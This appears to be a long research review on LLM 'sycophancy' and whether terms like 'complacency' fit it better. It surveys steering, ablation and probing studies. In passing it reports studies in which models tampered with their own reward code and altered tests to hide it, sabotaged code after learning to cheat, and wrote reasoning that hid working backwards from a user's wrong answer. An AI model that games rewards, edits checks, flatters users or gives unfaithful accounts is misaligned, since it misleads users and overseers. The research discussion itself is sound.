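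The results fit better with a general tendency to revise answers based on whatever the prompt contains than with a desire for approval. An employee who wanted her manager's approval would not usually side with a textbook against him. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad call the general tendency *in-context updating*. On their account, the model in case A gives the man's unsupported statement too much weight as evidence.

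The models still followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from an acquaintance, as the smaller models had. A wish for approval could explain this remaining difference, but so could a habit of deferring to users. The setting may also hide a wish for approval, because people who ask exam questions usually want the right answer, which could give a model that sought their approval a reason to trust the textbook.

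### An answer the user never sees

A goal of approval should have less influence when the user will never learn the model's answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this by telling the models who would see each answer. In one condition, the user would see it and could respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it, and the user could never retrieve it or work out what it was. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that their score depended only on factual correctness.

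The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions. This result would mean little if the models had failed to process the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and whether the user could reply. In a separate task, the models chose between two options. In one version, the first option earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while the second earned 0.4 points either way. The better option therefore depended on whether the user received the response, and the researchers report that the models could use this information when it was relevant.

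This is the most direct evidence against the idea that these models agree to be liked. An employee who praised her manager's speech just as warmly in her private diary would probably mean it, or be praising it from habit. But the test does not rule out every motive. The models were told that the user's approval would not affect their score, so a model that wanted approval only as a means to a high score had no reason to seek it in either condition. Each answer was also a single letter, which left no room for warmth or tact. A model might flatter the author in case B only when she could read the flattery, and a multiple-choice test would not detect this.

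The same researchers compared how often different models change their answers, including on questions that the models had first got wrong and for which the suggested answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from a user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 changed its answer much less often than Sonnet 5, whoever made the suggestion. System prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less likely to accept good information from other sources. A score on a test of agreeable behaviour can therefore be low because the model tends to keep its answers whatever the source, or high because it tends to accept suggestions from any source.

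### Removing the weights behind agreement

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also looked inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, for the parameters that support agreement with users. For each model they collected 512 examples in which it had given up a correct answer because the user favoured a wrong one or doubted the right one. They then estimated what would happen to those replies if they set a single parameter, w, to zero:

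predicted rise in loss = −w × slope of the loss with respect to w

The loss is the negative logarithm of the reply's probability, so it rises as the reply becomes less likely. The researchers protected the parameters that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions. They then set 1,000 of the others to zero, about one parameter in ten million, choosing those whose removal should make the agreeing replies least likely.

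The altered models gave the answer a user was pressing for less often, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, such as being told "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular answer. They performed about as well as the original models on unrelated tasks. However, their answers also changed less in response to experts, reference works and tools, including when these would have corrected a mistake. None of the 512 examples involved such sources, so the parameters that support agreement with users must also support updating more generally.

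When the researchers repeated the selection using reliable sources and no user opinions, only about a third of the 1,000 parameters were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples reproduced 70 to 85% of them, so some of the parameters missing from the reliable-source selection may be specific to users. The result for "I'd be pleased" is also hard to interpret, because the sentence names an answer as well as expressing a wish, and the named answer alone could explain the result.

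### Separate directions for agreement and praise

An employee who wants approval can get it by agreeing or by praising. If one wish to please explained both behaviours in chatbots, one might expect them to share some internal cause. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, examined how models represent three behaviours:

- *sycophantic agreement*, in which the reply repeats a claim by the user that is false;
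- *genuine agreement*, in which the reply repeats a claim by the user that is true;
- *sycophantic praise*, in which the reply contains exaggerated praise of the user, whether or not the answer is right.

If a user says he believes 18 − 12 is 5, the reply "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5" contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. Praise can't be checked against a correct answer, so the team had the user introduce himself as a mathematics professor. Calling a professor brilliant for a simple subtraction is excessive even when he gets it right.

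A model may repeat a false claim because it lacks the correct information. The team therefore kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when asked neutrally. The model had to assign the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely one and produce it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. The questions covered arithmetic and eight sets of simple statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means.

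A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged these lists over replies that showed a behaviour and over replies that did not:

direction for a behaviour = average with the behaviour − average without it

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning they are the same and 0 meaning they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers, which suggests that the model represented only agreement in general at that stage. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise stayed below 0.2 in its cosine with each of the other two. Four other models, from OpenAI, Meta and Qwen, showed the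 same pattern.

To test whether these directions affect what a model writes, the team *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its internal activity while it produced a reply. The team strengthened sycophantic agreement and praise, but weakened genuine agreement because it was already at its maximum. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
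|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
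| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

In every row, the targeted behaviour changed much more than the other two. This remained true when the team removed the directions for the other two behaviours before steering.

The effects were weaker on harder questions that the team had not filtered for the model's knowledge. On a set of common misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's false claim in 49.8% of its answers before steering. Strong steering against sycophantic agreement lowered this rate to 45.3%, and steering towards it raised the rate to 52.7%. The rate of genuine agreement changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. In a multi-turn conversation test, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model start agreeing with the user about a quarter of a turn earlier, while steering along the direction for genuine agreement had almost no effect.

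The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement may differ because the model represents whether a statement is true, which is a simpler explanation than two kinds of agreement. By definition, sycophantic agreement repeats a false claim and genuine agreement repeats a true one, and the experiment used questions the model could answer correctly. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception. They also derived the directions from example replies they had constructed. On the filtered questions, the unsteered models almost never agreed with a false claim, so the experiment shows how to produce sycophantic agreement more clearly than it shows why it normally occurs.

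Whether agreeable behaviour is one thing or several seems to depend on the model and on which types one compares. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared agreement about facts with agreement about opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other type of question as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, agreement about opinions varied by 59% when the model was steered with the opinion direction, but by only 19% with the fact direction.

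### What separability does to the idea of one wish to please

These findings count against a single internal "pleasing" signal that turns agreement and praise up and down together. They do not rule out a single goal that leads to both behaviours through separate routes, since steering either route would leave the goal unchanged. The employee who wants promotion, for example, uses different skills to agree and to compose a compliment. If a drug took away her ability to compliment people, she would still agree with them and want the promotion as much as before.

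Evidence for such a goal would have to come from earlier in the model's processing. The goal would be more plausible if researchers found an internal state whose removal reduced agreement, praise and validation together. Even better evidence would be a model that agreed more when it was prevented from giving praise, since this would suggest that one behaviour was compensating for the other. Vennemeyer and colleagues found little change in the behaviours they were not steering, but they mostly strengthened agreement and praise rather than blocking them, so even a model with such a goal would have had nothing to compensate for.

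Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed parameters behind factual agreement and checked whether the same parameters also supported excessive praise of users' work or validation of users' conduct. They found no consistent evidence of a shared mechanism. This result fits several separate habits better than a single goal of winning approval. However, they searched only for parameters that affect factual answers, so they could have missed such a goal if it mainly affects cases B and C.

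### Modes named after motives

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) divides agreeable behaviour differently, by the reason for it. It proposes three modes, based on a questionnaire model of human personality. In the "passive affiliative" mode, agreement comes from warmth and a wish for harmony; in "strategic ingratiation", from a desire for approval and social reward; and in the "defensive conflict-avoidant" mode, from a sense that disagreement is risky. If researchers could tell from a model's internal activity which mode was at work, that would seriously weaken premise 2.

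The team gave Google's Gemma 2 9B 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a respected doctor praising a patient who has private doubts about her treatment. Each situation came with a system prompt that assigned the model a character. The character for strategic ingratiation would "prioritize social reward over strict honesty when the two are in tension". The other prompts described a person devoted to harmony, a person afraid of backlash, and a balanced person used as a neutral baseline.

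The replies in the three modes were similar. When another model read them along with replies from the baseline and a frank character, it identified the right character only 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But a simple classifier using Gemma's internal activity told the modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

The researchers wrote the motives into the prompts, so this result reveals little about why models agree without such prompts. Each mode had one fixed description, and the classifier only needed to detect which description the prompt contained.

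Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote 80 new situations without describing a character. A classifier trained on these separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. However, each mode had its own kind of situation. In the warmth cases, someone vulnerable sought reassurance; in the approval cases, agreeing could bring a promotion or recognition; and in the conflict cases, someone hostile threatened confrontation. A classifier could reach this accuracy by recognising the kind of situation. The one they trained used the model's activity from before any reply, so its accuracy did not depend on whether the model went on to agree.

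A stricter test is to train the classifier on the character prompts and apply it to the new situations. Without any adjustment, it did little better than chance, which is 33.3%. After the researchers adjusted for a constant difference between the two sets of data, its accuracy was 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. So the two sets have something in common, but it may be their subject matter. The description of the fearful character mentions backlash and disapproval, and the situations with a hostile counterpart in effect do too.

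Researchers also tested whether the directions for the modes influence the output. Adding the strategic-ingratiation directions to a neutral run reproduced about 98% of the change caused by the full character description. Removing the directions caused less than 7% of the disruption caused by disabling a whole layer. The directions were therefore enough to produce much of the effect but not necessary for it, though the second figure is low partly because disabling a whole layer is so drastic.

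The paper's boldest claim is that training has made models conflict-avoidant rather than approval-seeking by default. Its evidence is that the neutral runs were closest to the conflict-avoidant mode in 84.7% of situations at layer 18. In the text of the replies, however, they were most often closest to strategic ingratiation. The neutral baseline was also a character, described as thoughtful and balanced, and that description may simply resemble a cautious person's more than a charmer's. The researchers did not examine Gemma as it was before its later training, so they cannot attribute the result to that training.

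Jain and colleagues call the modes' names "convenient handles" and accept that the modes may reflect regularities in the text rather than motivational states. McDermott's substitution supports this reading. If the modes were called G1, G2 and G3, every measurement would still hold, but the names would no longer suggest that the model seeks approval in one mode and fears conflict in another.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automatically extracted a direction for "sycophancy". They instructed models to display the trait or to avoid it, and took the difference between the average internal activity in the two cases. Adding this direction made replies more sycophantic, and tracking it helped to predict how further training would change a model. But the direction reflects everything that changes when a model follows an instruction to be sycophantic, which may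 include agreement, praise and enthusiasm. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that adding a direction averaged in this way can shift several distinct behaviours at once, so its success does not show that the behaviours have a single cause.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

The example that looks most like pursuing a goal comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, adding that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not readily calculate the cosine. It wrote out a series of steps, gave the cosine as roughly 0.8, and confirmed the answer of 4.

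The researchers traced which internal features had contributed to the figure of 0.8 and found that the model had divided the 4 from the user's message by 5, which gave an intermediate value that would lead to 4. The model had worked backwards from the answer, although its written steps looked like a calculation that started from the question.

Choosing a step because it leads to a given result is adapting means to an end, which is more than a habit of saying "you're right". But in the trace, that end is arriving at 4, which is not the same as pleasing the user. A model could learn to fit its working to an answer in the prompt from textbooks and worked solutions, which contain many examples of working that fits its answer. An experiment could test whether approval matters by attributing the 4 to an answer key and telling the model that the user hopes it is wrong. If the model still worked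 backwards to 4, approval would be an unlikely reason. The example shows that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it reached an answer, even when that reasoning mentions a wish to help.

### From flattery to tampering with rewards

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether training a model on agreeable behaviour also leads to behaviour it was not trained on. They trained an early Claude model on a series of tasks in which dishonest behaviour could earn reward. In the first tasks, the model could earn it by matching a user's political views or by flattering the user. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The last task gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, and the researchers did not train it to tamper with this code.

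After training on the earlier tasks, the model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. A model without this training never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to be sycophantic in the early tasks reduced tampering but did not eliminate it.

The rate is only about 0.14%, and the researchers had designed the tasks to reward dishonesty at each stage. Even so, the model carried over something more general than a habit of agreeing. The result fits better with a tendency to exploit whatever determines the score, or in a few cases perhaps with a goal of getting reward, which Turner says needs separate evidence. Flattery would then have been one of several ways to earn a high score. A wish for approval is a doubtful explanation, because secretly rewriting a reward would not please anyone.

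Later work has focused on cheating rather than flattery. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and other researchers, mostly at Anthropic, found that a model which learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks also began to sabotage code and behave deceptively in unrelated settings. This spread was much weaker when the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, which is hard to explain if training instils only a narrow habit. But the experiment involved cheating on code, so it does not show that a chatbot which praises weak short stories will develop worse behaviour.

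## "Complacency" and other proposed replacements for "sycophancy"

Premise 5 is that "complacency" names agreeable behaviour without implying a motive. Germani and Spitale use the word for a model's tendency not to question what users write, look for corrective information, or resist reward signals that favour agreement. Even if they are right about "sycophancy", they could be wrong about its replacement, because "complacency" may have unwanted meanings of its own.

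### The case for "complacency"

Germani and Spitale trace "complacency" to a Latin verb meaning "to please greatly". By their account, it first described a state of being content or soothed. In French, *complaisance* came to mean going along with others indulgently, and in modern English "complacent" also became a criticism of someone who fails to notice problems. They argue that the word never implied strategy, manipulation or a desire for social advantage. A system can therefore be complacent simply by failing to challenge the user.

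They also think complacency is easier to study, because sycophancy presupposes motives that nobody can measure in a machine. They suggest several measures, which a researcher could apply to case A:

- sensitivity to framing, or how much the answer changes when the user says he is fairly sure;
- acceptance of false premises, or how often the model answers "Why is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?" without disputing the premise;
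- unsolicited correction, or how often it corrects a false statement when nobody has asked it to;
- stability, or whether the answer stays the same after a slight rewording.

These measures are compatible with either word. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues measured sensitivity to users' opinions and called it sycophancy, without having to detect a motive.

Stability is also a doubtful measure of agreement, because wording can change an answer for other reasons. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, either with two options such as "valid" and "void" or in a yes-or-no form. For the English texts, the yes-or-no form raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also favoured "no" when asked whether they *disagreed*, although "no" then expresses agreement. A researcher who relied on stability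 would record complacency here, even though the answers were not shifting towards anyone's view.

The part of the definition about resisting reward signals is harder to apply, because the finished chatbot in case A receives none.

### What a replacement should do

The reason to replace "sycophancy" is that it implies a motive, so the new word should not. It should cover agreement, praise and emotional validation, or writers will need several words where they now use one. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* adopts a similarly wide range from Du and colleagues, who distinguished between alignment with false claims, with judgements the system has not evaluated, and with the user's emotional state. The word should also be clear to newcomers and should not understate the harm.

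Finally, the term should separate unwarranted agreement from warranted agreement. If a user gives a good argument against a chatbot's answer, the chatbot ought to change it. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on testing models over several turns, criticises an earlier test for labelling every change of answer after a scripted rebuttal as sycophancy. It also draws on research into emotional support, which finds that real support means recognising what a person feels and faces without agreeing with their mistakes. In case C, a reply could acknowledge that the man dreaded telling his friend and still say that he broke a promise, and the term should not cover that reply just because it is warm.

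Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal directions for agreement and praise, so a single name for both may group behaviours that have different causes. That is acceptable if the name refers to a family of outputs, just as doctors use "cough" for a symptom of many illnesses without assuming that every cough has the same cause.

### "Complacency" in the three cases

"Complacency" fits case A fairly well. Someone who lets a false claim about the Great Wall pass is recognisably complacent, although the chatbot goes a little further by telling the man he is right.

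"Complacency" fits case B badly. A complacent editor might accept a weak story without reading it closely, but calling the story moving and original is more than failing to object. Germani and Spitale could reply that, in text, going along with a proud author takes the form of praise. Some evidence supports this. Naveed and Fain found that feedback became more negative when users said they disliked a text, which "going along with the user" describes better than "flattery" does. But if "complacency" means going along with the user, the word adds only a suggestion of passivity, which is misleading for a reply full of compliments.

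In case C, the man asks whether he did anything wrong, so there is no claim for the reply to leave unchallenged. "Complacent" would suit a reply that did not mention the broken promise and gave tips for the holiday. The actual reply supplies a justification, that he was right to put his own needs first.

### Self-satisfaction

Merriam-Webster defines *complacency* as self-satisfaction, "especially when accompanied by unawareness of actual dangers or deficiencies". Germani and Spitale cite this entry but paraphrase it as "passive satisfaction". Self-satisfaction is a mental state, and if a chatbot has no wants, it presumably has no self-satisfaction either.

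Germani and Spitale cannot easily defend "complacency" by saying that a technical term may drop part of a word's everyday meaning, because they do not accept that defence for the motive in "sycophancy". A better defence is that the false suggestion in "complacency" misleads people less. Someone who thinks a chatbot wants approval will expect it to find new ways of pleasing people and to act differently when nobody can see its answer, whereas someone who thinks it is smug will mostly expect it not to check things, which is often true. This is an advantage over "sycophancy", but a plain phrase such as "unwarranted agreement" has the same advantage and does not suggest smugness.

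The word's history is also less helpful to Germani and Spitale than they suggest. According to Merriam-Webster's *'Complacent' vs. 'Complaisant'*, "complacent" has for centuries also meant "inclined to please or oblige", like "complaisant". The senses "self-satisfied" and "unconcerned" developed in the late eighteenth century and are now so dominant that many people consider the older use a mistake. Dictionary.com's entry for *complacency* likewise marks "inclination to please" as archaic. That older sense comes close to Cotra's sycophant, who wants only approval. Germani and Spitale can still say that the older sense involved no scheme to gain an advantage, but they also claim that complacency requires no motive, and an inclination to please may well be a motive.

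"Complaisance" would describe a yielding reply more accurately. Merriam-Webster's entry for *complaisant* includes the sense "tending to consent to others' wishes" and notes that the word often implies passivity. But the same entry lists it among words that mean "having the desire or disposition to please", so the term still implies a motive. It is also rare, and many readers would probably take it for a misspelling of "complacence".

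### Automation complacency

Researchers who study how people work with machines already use "automation complacency" to mean a human operator's failure to check an automated system adequately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review in the journal *Human Factors*, reports that it occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A pilot who is busy with the radio, for example, may become complacent and stop checking the autopilot.

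Suppose the man in case A is writing a school worksheet, has other work to finish, and copies the chatbot's answer without checking it. He is complacent in the human-factors sense, and the chatbot is complacent in Germani and Spitale's sense. If the school then concludes that "complacency contributed to the error", a reader can't tell whether this refers to the man or the chatbot. "AI complacency" would not be much clearer, because "automation complacency" already refers to the operator's lapse, even though its first word names the machine.

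Everyday usage can also suggest that the user is the complacent one. One of the recent examples in Merriam-Webster's entry includes the words "having one's ideas confirmed too often risks complacency", where the complacent person is the one whom others agree with.

Context would remove the ambiguity in a paper that only measured model outputs. But much of Germani and Spitale's article is about teaching people to question what chatbots tell them, and both kinds of complacency come up constantly in that discussion.

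### Seven other candidates

The table compares "complacency" with seven alternatives. The ratings are judgements based on each term's ordinary meaning and any technical meaning it already has.

| Term | Free of motives and attitudes | What it covers | Separates unwarranted from warranted | Clear to a stranger | Keeps the harm in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Partly | Agreement, some validation | Partly | No | Partly |
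| Agreement bias | Yes | Agreement | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Acquiescence | Partly | Agreement | No | Partly | No |
| Deference | No | Agreement | No | Yes | No |
| Capitulation | Partly | Reversals under pressure | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Over-accommodation | Partly | All three, loosely | Yes | No | No |
| Uncritical agreement | Mostly | Agreement, some validation | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Preference-Aligned Output Distortion | Yes | All three, loosely | Yes | No | Partly |

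**Agreement bias.** Batzner and colleagues point out that Lim and Lee used "sycophancy" in the August 2024 version of a preprint and "agreeableness bias" in the October version, now titled *Measuring Agreeableness Bias in Multimodal Models* (2024). Agreeableness is a personality trait in people, so this change replaced one human characteristic with another. "Agreement bias" avoids that problem, and "bias" suggests a departure from what the evidence supports. But the term does not naturally cover praise, such as telling an author that her story is moving.

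**Acquiescence.** Survey researchers use "acquiescence bias" for people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. Braun cites estimates of around 10% for this effect. One explanation is that respondents are reluctant to contradict the questionnaire's assumed authority, so the term can suggest a social motive. Braun looked for this bias in models and found that they leaned towards "no" instead. If "acquiescence" also meant agreeable behaviour, a model could acquiesce to its users all the time and still show no acquiescence bias.

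**Deference** means treating someone's rank or knowledge as a reason to give way, which requires a form of social awareness. It is also often the right thing to do, and the word does not specify whom the model defers to. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In seven of eight models, a single note citing the source overturned between 45% and 88% of correct answers, and most of the models followed the source more than the user.

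Kumar and Chopra then removed internal directions associated with each kind of endorsement. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with the user by 16.8. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with the source by 10.8 points and agreement with the user by 41.6. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad deleted individual parameters from smaller models and found more overlap between the two kinds of endorsement, so the degree of separation may depend on the model and the method. Either way, a low rate of "deference" is hard to interpret unless the writer specifies whether the term refers to agreement with users or with sources.

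**Capitulation.** People capitulate when they give up a position they have held. In case A, the chatbot gave the correct answer to a different user, so it had no position to give up in its conversation with the man. Models seem to process a challenge to an earlier answer differently from an opinion stated before they answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a stated opinion acts early in processing and biases which answer the model retrieves. A bare "Are you sure?" works through a different set of attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of a text to another), which suppress the model's original answer.

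Even when the model reverses itself, pressure may not be the reason. Huang and Cai count as capitulation only the extra reversals that occur under pressure, compared with those after a neutral remark. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo 3 7B reversed a verdict after a neutral remark with an average probability of 0.46, so counting every reversal would have greatly exaggerated the effect of pressure. Huang and Cai's measure also includes reversals that correct a wrong verdict, so capitulation in their sense is not always a fault.

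**Over-accommodation.** In research on conversation, accommodation means adapting one's speech to the other person. People over-accommodate when they adapt more than the listener needs, as when a care worker uses baby talk with an older patient. Work on language models has kept this meaning. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that models adapt their style to users considerably more than users adapt theirs to models. Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026), in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, use the word to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs, which is nearer to the behaviour in cases A and C. A newcomer who read that a chatbot over-accommodates would not know whether it had copied the user's slang or endorsed the user's mistake.

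**Uncritical agreement** is the clearest of the seven terms for a general reader. Rehani and colleagues found that readers of conversations treat it as distinct from obsequiousness, so it does not easily cover the praise in case B. "Uncritical" also describes how the model arrived at its reply, which is usually unknown. A model can agree with a true claim without examining it, or endorse a false one after pages of apparent reasoning. "Unwarranted agreement" is better on this point, since anyone can compare the reply with the evidence to judge whether the agreement is warranted.

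**Preference-Aligned Output Distortion** is one of four terms that Roseland proposes, in a paper on human-like vocabulary for AI, to help replace words such as "hallucination", "deception" and "agency". Roseland treats the familiar words as approximations that writers should translate into descriptions of mechanisms. The term attributes only output to the model, and "distortion" makes clear that something has gone wrong.

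"Preference-aligned" is less neutral about causes because it suggests that the output follows somebody's preference. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an answer shifted pretrained models towards it. The man in case A may have only a mistaken belief about the Great Wall, not a preference.

Roseland's experiment lends the term little support. It tested another of the four constructs, "Output Distortion Under Constraint and Optimization", by putting models under explicit pressure to agree and to stay consistent. No distortion appeared when the correct information was explicitly available. Roseland concludes that such behaviour is more than surface agreement or obedience to instructions, but the result could equally mean that the correct information made the task easy. Roseland also describes the tested construct as covering behaviour often labelled "sycophantic", so it is unclear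 which of the new terms a writer should use for case A.

### New words for machine concepts

Roseland's terms combine existing words, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers should invent new ones. They assume that machines categorise the world differently from people. When researchers give a familiar name to something inside a model, they tend to assume that it matches the human concept. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would mark the word as new, for example by writing "sentiment-M", as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs from ours in ways nobody has yet worked out.

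They think a new word succeeds if it is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that a listener learns almost nothing from it. People must also be able to grasp the concept from what they already understand.

To show that new words can work, they added some to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. One word replaced "ensure" in requests for replies of a certain length, such as at least 600 words. In the test, the model never met these requirements without the new word and met them much more often with it. Another word represented what Gemma itself scores as a good reply. When requests asked for "extremely good" replies in this sense, Gemma rated the replies 3.8 out of 5 on average,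 compared with 3.2 when requests asked for the opposite.

Researchers could train a word for agreeable behaviour in the same way, using pairs in which the favoured reply endorses a user's mistake and the other corrects it. They could then request replies with a lot of this quality and check whether they also contained exaggerated praise. If they did, this would be some evidence that the model groups agreement and praise together, contrary to what Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest.

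However, an invented word has little to offer as a replacement for "sycophancy". Agreeable behaviour is output that goes further than the evidence supports. People set that standard, so the behaviour is not a machine concept in Hewitt and colleagues' sense. Their argument for invented words applies better to internal states, such as the directions that Jain and colleagues named after human motives.

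Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough because a longer description can always replace a new word. They reply that long descriptions make communication difficult. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant each time, and they could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good reply when the description would take a paragraph, but the chatbot's behaviour in case A can be described in two words, "unwarranted agreement".

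### The cost of replacing an established term

Dozens of papers, both of OpenAI's posts about GPT-4o and California's SB 1119 already use "sycophancy", so a new term would have to compete with it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) still uses the word for tests of very different things, including how quickly a model changes position under sustained pressure and how far it validates the way users want to see themselves. Someone who searched for "complacency" would miss this work and find studies of inattentive operators. If a company reported on "complacency" while a law regulated "sycophancy", lawyers would have to establish whether the two terms covered the same conduct.

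These drawbacks would be acceptable if "sycophancy" caused serious mistakes and "complacency" prevented them. Even specialists still use "sycophancy" in ways that suggest motives. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as "strategic agreement", although it then explains the strategy by what training rewards. But a writer can prevent that reading by defining "sycophancy" as a pattern of output, and would have to define "complacency" just as carefully to exclude smugness and careless users. Premise 5 is therefore only partly right. "Complacency" avoids the suggestion of scheming, but it implies a different mental state and describes only some of the behaviour.

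No single word on the list suits all three cases. For case A, "unwarranted agreement" is accurate, and "complacent" is tolerable if the reader knows that it refers to the model. "Capitulation" would fit only if the chatbot had first given the correct answer and then changed it after the man argued against it. The right term for case B is "unwarranted praise", because the reply includes unrequested compliments that the story does not deserve. Case C is "unwarranted validation" or, more plainly, the chatbot took the man's side. "Unwarranted" needs the most support in case C because the standard is other people's judgement of a broken promise, so a writer who uses the word should say whose judgement that was.

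## How researchers can word claims about agreeable models

A researcher who calls a model's agreement "unwarranted" has to say how much agreement the evidence would have justified. Researchers can do this in several ways, none of which requires attributing a motive to the model.

### The shift and the excess

The simplest measure compares two versions of the same question:

shift = probability of endorsement when the user asserts a claim − probability of endorsement when the user asks neutrally

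Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether the ferry to a small island runs on Sundays. If she asks neutrally, the probability that it answers yes is 0.20. If she adds that she thinks the ferry does run, the probability is 0.62, a shift of 0.42. These numbers are invented.

Part of this shift may be justified, because her opinion is evidence. She may have taken the ferry before or seen a timetable. Suppose that people in her position say they think it runs on Sundays 60% of the time when it does, and 35% of the time when it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in response to evidence, then gives the warranted probability:

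(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.35) = 0.30

The excess is the part of the shift that her opinion does not justify:

excess = observed probability − warranted probability = 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32

In case A, the excess would be almost as large as the shift, because a stranger's fairly confident opinion is very little evidence about what is visible from the Moon.

The subtraction is only meaningful if the model's rate of yes answers reflects the probability the model assigns to the claim. A person who thought there was a 30% chance of a Sunday ferry would answer no every time if she had to choose between yes and no. Researchers can avoid this problem by prompting the model for a probability.

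The warranted probability also depends on the evidence available when the model answers, not on what later proves true. If the ferry does run on Sundays, the chatbot's yes was correct, but the excess is still 0.32. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue for this rule on the grounds that good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported claim is sometimes true. The excess measures the undue weight that, on their account, models give to users' claims.

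### The same opinion from someone else

In practice, nobody knows how often people in the woman's position are right. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore compare a model's response to the user's opinion with its response to the same opinion from someone else. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each question came with no opinion, with the opinion of a named third person, or with the same opinion introduced by "I believe".

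The team measured changes in log odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the stated probability. On this scale, a move from 1% to 5% counts as a larger revision than a move from 50% to 54%. The part of the change that is specific to the user is:

user effect = log odds with the user's opinion − log odds with the third person's opinion

| Model | Effect of adding a third person's opinion | Further effect when the opinion is the user's |
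|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user effect was statistically significant in all six models, but its size varied greatly. An effect of 1.16 would raise a probability from 50% to 76%, and one of 0.08 would raise it only to 52%. For GPT-4o mini, the third person's opinion produced about four-fifths of the total change. A researcher who compared only the neutral question with the user's opinion would have attributed all of that change to deference to the user.

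The comparison has two weaknesses. A prompt that includes only one person's opinion may imply that the user shares it, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, so the subtraction may remove some agreeable behaviour. A model that overreacts to everyone's opinions would have a small user effect even though its total excess is large.

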